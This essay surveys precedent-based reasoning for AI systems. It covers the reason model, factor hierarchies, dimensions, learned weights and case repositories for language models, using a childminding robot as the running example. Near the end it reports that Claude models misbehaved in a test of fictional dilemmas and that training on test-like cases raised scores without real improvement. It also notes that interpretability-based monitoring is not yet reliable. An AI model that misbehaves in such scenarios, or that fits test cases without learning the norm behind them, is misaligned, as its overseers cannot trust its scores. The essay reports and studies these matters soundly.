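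Morello and Ciabattoni turn this into a majority vote for the result model, which uses only facts and outcomes. They contrast it with a stricter version that makes no prediction when precedents conflict, and so abstains more often as conflicts increase. In one of their examples, adding an exact duplicate of an earlier case breaks a tie. In Leo's family, such a vote might mostly reflect who was at home more often.

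Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, propose estimating each precedent's reliability from how often other decisions agree with it. They also add a statistical method for combining precedents that point in opposite directions. Weighting precedents by agreement makes sense if most disagreements are mistakes or noise. But if two families have different values, it gives more weight to whichever view is more common in the data.

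Conflicts also make explanations harder. Canavotto leaves open whether existing methods for generating explanations from consistent precedents can extend to inconsistent ones, and whether the results would be sensible. Mr C could get a clear answer that cites Mr A's case and explains why Mrs B's doesn't help him. But if precedents supported both sides equally, an honest explanation would have to include a precedent for the opposite decision.

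## What the method needs from outside, and rival ways to supply it

The robot that kept Leo indoors started with a list of factors his family had written, and it already had the information that he had a cold. The reason model supplies neither the list nor the information. Its definitions begin with a fact situation in which each factor is either present or absent, so any earlier mistake carries over into the decision.

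### Finding the factors

In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty define base-level factors as concepts whose application nobody disputes. Few of the factors a family would think of first meet this definition. A runny nose comes close, but "urgent need" doesn't, because a neighbour may think a need is urgent when the ladder's owner thinks it is trivial.

Small errors of recognition also add up. If a robot judges each of ten factors correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole fact situation right only about 60% of the time. Many of those errors will be harmless, because the decision usually depends on two or three factors. Errors that do affect the decision at least show up in the explanation. If the robot says it kept Leo in because of his cold, Nina can see that he doesn't have one.

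A factor that nobody listed is more dangerous. Suppose Leo develops asthma and the list doesn't mention it. The robot asks for help only when the precedents don't settle a situation, and it can't tell this situation from an old one that they do settle, so it will send him out without asking. His parents can add asthma to the list, as Nina added the party, but only after they notice that something went wrong.

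A current language model could probably do much of the work of recognising the relevant factors from a description of the situation. That would reintroduce an opaque component, though in a limited role. People can check the answer to "Is the neighbour's need urgent?" much more easily than they can check a verdict produced in a single step.

### Matters of degree

Leo either has a cousin with him or he doesn't, but a fever can be slight or severe. The simplest solution is a threshold, such as a factor that applies at 38 °C or above. The robot then treats 38 and 40 alike and ignores 37.9, and somebody has to choose the threshold in advance.

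The alternative is to build the scale into the logic. Horty's *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2017) extends two models of precedent to such scales, called dimensions. It responds to problems raised by Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law. The last chapter of Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* also covers dimensions.

Leo's case illustrates the basic idea. If Sam keeps him in at a temperature of 38.5, the family must also keep him in at 39 when nothing else has changed. If Nina lets him out at 37.6, he may also go out at 37.2. Only temperatures between 37.6 and 38.5 remain open, and later rulings will narrow that range without anyone choosing a threshold.

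This works only if moving up the scale always strengthens the case for the same decision. Outdoor temperature doesn't meet this condition, because 20 °C favours going out while both −10 °C and 40 °C favour staying in. The family would need one scale for how cold it is and another for how hot.

### Concepts between the facts and the decision

People usually make intermediate judgments before reaching a decision, such as whether a need is urgent or a child has behaved well. Canavotto and Horty's 2023 work arranges factors in a hierarchy so that precedents govern these judgments too. Base-level factors support or oppose intermediate factors, which in turn support or oppose others, up to the final decision.

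Canavotto and Horty illustrate this with Jack and Jo, whose children now want ice cream. Both parents agree that good behaviour at home favours giving a child ice cream and that misbehaviour at school counts against it. Tidying their room counts as good behaviour at home. Folding clothes and making the bed count towards a tidy room, while throwing toys on the floor counts against it. At school, being inattentive and interrupting the teacher count as misbehaviour, while handing in homework counts against a finding of misbehaviour.

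Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor. She has handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Jo decides that the folded clothes are enough to make the room tidy, so Emma behaved at home. Jo also decides that Emma's inattention counts as misbehaviour at school. Jo lets her have ice cream because she behaved at home. Each decision ranks one reason above another, and the last ranks good behaviour at home above misbehaviour at school.

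Max has made his bed and interrupted his teacher. His situation shares no base-level factor with Emma's, but Jack must still let him have ice cream. Nothing counts against concluding that Max tidied his room or that he misbehaved at school. So Max, like Emma, behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already ranked the first reason above the second.

Suppose the robot had recorded only the base-level factors and the outcome. Its record would show that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive, but that priority has no bearing on making beds or interrupting teachers, so Jack could refuse. Canavotto and Horty call this kind of compression "flattening". They conclude from such examples that intermediate decisions have logical force and are more than an aid to thinking.

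With a hierarchy of factors, a robot needs to ask fewer questions, since one ruling can apply to situations that look different on the surface. The hierarchy also helps the robot recognize factors. "Urgent need" could become an intermediate factor, supported by things that are easier to observe, such as water coming through a ceiling. A hierarchy also allows another kind of explanation. In the abstract of a 2023 talk on the University of Maryland page, Canavotto describes generating arguments from the way basic factors support higher-level concepts, instead of citing a similar precedent.

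Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors should play no part in constraint. The top-level questions in a legal hierarchy, called issues, come from legislation, leading precedents or authoritative commentaries, and judges must resolve them. Base-level factors often match phrases that judges use. But the intermediate factors, as Canavotto and Horty quote him, "do not form part of the law". Engineers added them to describe how judges had reasoned, and judges might not recognise them. Bench-Capon adds that they first appeared in CATO, a program for teaching legal argument, to group factors that could replace or cancel one another, and that later programs dropped them.

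Canavotto and Horty don't dispute this account of the law, a field in which they claim no expertise. They reply that they want to understand normative reasoning more generally, and that families, for instance, broadly agree that making one's bed is part of tidying one's room. Rankings of intermediate factors have little force where people disagree about the hierarchy, but the same is true of base-level factors. As for CATO, folding clothes and making the bed can replace each other in an argument because both help to tidy a room, so the intermediate factor explains why they are grouped together.

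The reply works for a household, where the robot can ask Jo whether she thinks in these terms. But it increases the demand for reasons, because Jo would have to approve four rankings to settle one request for ice cream, while most parents would only say "because you've been good at home." If the software fills in the other steps, Bench-Capon's objection applies again, because the robot will then hold Jack to rankings that an engineer supplied.

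### When one feature changes the force of another

Flattening can also create constraints. In another example from Canavotto and Horty, Emma has folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive. Jo decides that the homework makes Emma's behaviour at school acceptable, and allows her ice cream because she behaved at home. The flattened record ranks folding clothes above inattention. Max then folds his clothes but is inattentive and hands in no homework. Under the flattened record he must be allowed ice cream, although he misbehaved at school and, in Jo's view, Emma did not.

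Bench-Capon includes the homework in Jo's flattened reason, since it neutralised the inattention. Canavotto and Horty answer that the homework is not a reason for ice cream, because parents expect it anyway, and that it only stops the inattention from counting. They borrow the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's term *enabler* for a consideration that lets a reason count but is not itself a reason. They acknowledge that the standard reason model does not accommodate enablers, and they leave open whether the hierarchy can define them.

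The question of enablers is part of a larger dispute about whether a reason has the same direction and weight wherever it occurs. Atomists hold that it does. Holists such as Dancy hold that both depend on context, so a fact that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. The reason model is atomist about direction, since each factor must always favour the same decision.

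The usual repair is to describe the factor more narrowly. If a promise no longer counts once the other person releases you from it, the factor can be "a promise still in force". A few such repairs may be enough in a small domain, such as lending tools. A committed holist will expect the exceptions to continue indefinitely. That is a serious worry in a domain as wide as childcare, because designers would have to foresee every exception to a factor, which is the same problem that made hand-written rules fail.

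### Estimating weights instead

Alcaraz and colleagues deal with context by adding considerations that are not reasons. An undercutter cancels a reason, an attenuator weakens it and an amplifier strengthens it. In their example, your mother has given you a cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise (weight 2) and your pleasure (weight 2) favour eating it. Your niece's hunger (weight 3) and her pleasure (weight 2) favour giving it to her. She stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (weight 3).

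Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 5 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it. But your niece regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1, and your mother releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight from 2 to 0. Eating now scores 4 − 2 = 2 and giving scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the verdict reverses, although neither new fact is a reason for or against either option.

The weights in this example are invented, but Alcaraz and colleagues learn weights from decided cases using a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each by the number of training cases it gets right. The better lists are more likely to survive, some combine to form new ones, and random changes keep the search from getting stuck. This continues for up to 100 generations.

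Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. They generated a large random network of considerations, gave each a weight, and calculated the right answer in 500 smaller cases drawn from it, each with five options. Then they hid the weights, had the algorithm estimate them from 200 of the cases, and used the other 300 for validation. The algorithm chose correctly in about 90% of the validation cases when the network had 50 considerations, and in well above 80% when it had 100.

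Alcaraz and colleagues also tried four formulas for combining weights, and replaced the answers in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones. Even at 40%, average accuracy was between 90.6% and 94.7%, depending on the formula. This surprised them, so they ran another test in which every consideration had the same weight and the algorithm learned nothing. Accuracy was about 70% for three of the formulas and 62% for the simplest. Much of the success therefore came from information the researchers had supplied about which considerations bear on which options. In their results, learned weights were only 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate than uniform ones, less than the 30 to 40 points they credit to good weights.

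The resistance to noise is attractive because contradictory precedents cause so much trouble in the reason model. But random errors tend to cancel out, and people's errors are often biased in the same direction. If Sam consistently overestimates the danger of fresh air, the algorithm will learn his mistake. The synthetic cases also came from the same kind of model that the algorithm was fitting, so the experiments couldn't show whether human judgements have this structure. Alcaraz and colleagues say they have not tested the framework on real-world data.

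Learning weights also removes the binding force of individual precedents. The algorithm fits as many cases as possible, so it may contradict Nina's ruling to fit twenty of Sam's. And nobody can trace a weight of 2.7 to a particular ruling and overrule that ruling.

In his earlier work *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty represented reasons in a default logic, whose rules hold unless something defeats them, and ranked the rules without numbers. Alcaraz and colleagues object that a ranking offers no natural way to add reasons together. Two weak reasons may jointly outweigh a strong one, but a ranking of single reasons doesn't determine when they do.

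The objection applies only in part to the precedent model, even though Horty says in the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent* that the account can be reformulated in that same default logic. The precedent model ranks sets of factors, so Ana can rule that an urgent need and a good record together outweigh the ladder's expense, even if neither would alone. But the model gives no way to derive the strength of a combination from its parts. If urgent need outweighs expense in one case and the family's own plans in another, it doesn't follow that urgent need outweighs both at once.

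With numerical weights the robot would have an answer here, whereas under the precedent model it has to ask Ana. The question is a nuisance, but asking seems better than adding weights when reasons overlap. "Expensive" and "hard to replace" are partly the same worry, so a robot that adds their weights may count that worry twice.

### Precedents for language models

Other researchers have applied precedents to language models without using a formal logic. *Case Repositories* (Feng and colleagues 2023), from a University of Washington team, proposes a collection of cases to guide a model's answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares such methods with theories of how judges decide.

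The team began with questions from an online legal-advice forum and existing case studies. In one case, somebody wanted a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers wrote five types of response, from a warning about content policy to specific advice, and asked legal experts which they preferred and what would change their minds. An expert might, for example, prefer a different response if many of the players were children. A language model then varied the original cases by changing the factors the experts had named, and members of the public judged possible responses to the new cases. When Caputo wrote most of the essay, in spring 2024, the team had not yet used the repository to train a model. Caputo has since begun working with the team.

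Caputo sees an advantage in using example cases rather than training a model on general principles, because a principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to interpret fairness from its training data. Examples make the meaning more specific. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out, and the repository doesn't determine which similarities the model will use. Caputo concludes that nobody can fully predict how the model will apply the cases to a new one.

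*Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, proposes using precedents to align decisions by both people and AI. When a language model reads precedents and draws its own analogies, as it does there, the precedents influence its answers, perhaps strongly, but there is again no test of whether a particular answer respects them. In the reason model, a short program can check whether a decision makes the case base inconsistent.

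That test is possible only because someone has listed the factors in advance. Caputo objects to this step in the Washington project because experts who choose the dimensions also decide whose concerns count, which narrows the range of views the cases can express. Caputo would rather have a model generate varied cases and let the public work out which differences matter. The choice is partly between openness to considerations nobody listed and a constraint that people can verify. For a robot minding one family's children, a verifiable constraint seems more valuable, since the family can write its own list, but a chatbot with millions of users has no obvious authority to consult for one.

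The 2022 argument for precedents also assumed that people can't tell what norms a trained system has learned, but newer work weakens that assumption somewhat. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved test scores, but separate audits showed no benefit. This suggests that a model can learn to give the right verdicts on a narrow set of cases without learning the norm behind them.

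It is still difficult to read the norms back out of a model. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So "opaque" is too strong a word for the best-studied models, but Nina still couldn't find the ruling that kept Leo indoors in one of them and remove it.

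### Attempts to combine them, and the evidence so far

A natural compromise is to use a language model to process the text and a formal system to apply the constraints. AXAIS, the Vienna project on translating traffic codes and other written norms, has a similar aim. According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, it runs from December 2024 to November 2028 with €594,956 in funding. Its keywords include large language models and answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a computer searches for solutions that satisfy a set of rules.

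If a language model mistranslates a traffic regulation, a person who knows the notation can read the result and correct it before a car relies on it. This is an advantage over training the car on the regulation directly, but someone has to read the translated rules, and large codes contain many of them. Ciabattoni presented the project in July 2024 at a workshop in Florence on computational law for autonomous cars. Ciabattoni's 2025 paper with Morello and Gray deals with conflicting precedents, a problem that the case-based part of such a system would face.

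The published support for the 2022 proposal consists mainly of theorems and small invented examples. None of the later titles on Canavotto's publication list mentions an implementation or a trial with users. Canavotto calls the robot childminder "a possible application" in an April 2023 abstract included in the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues.
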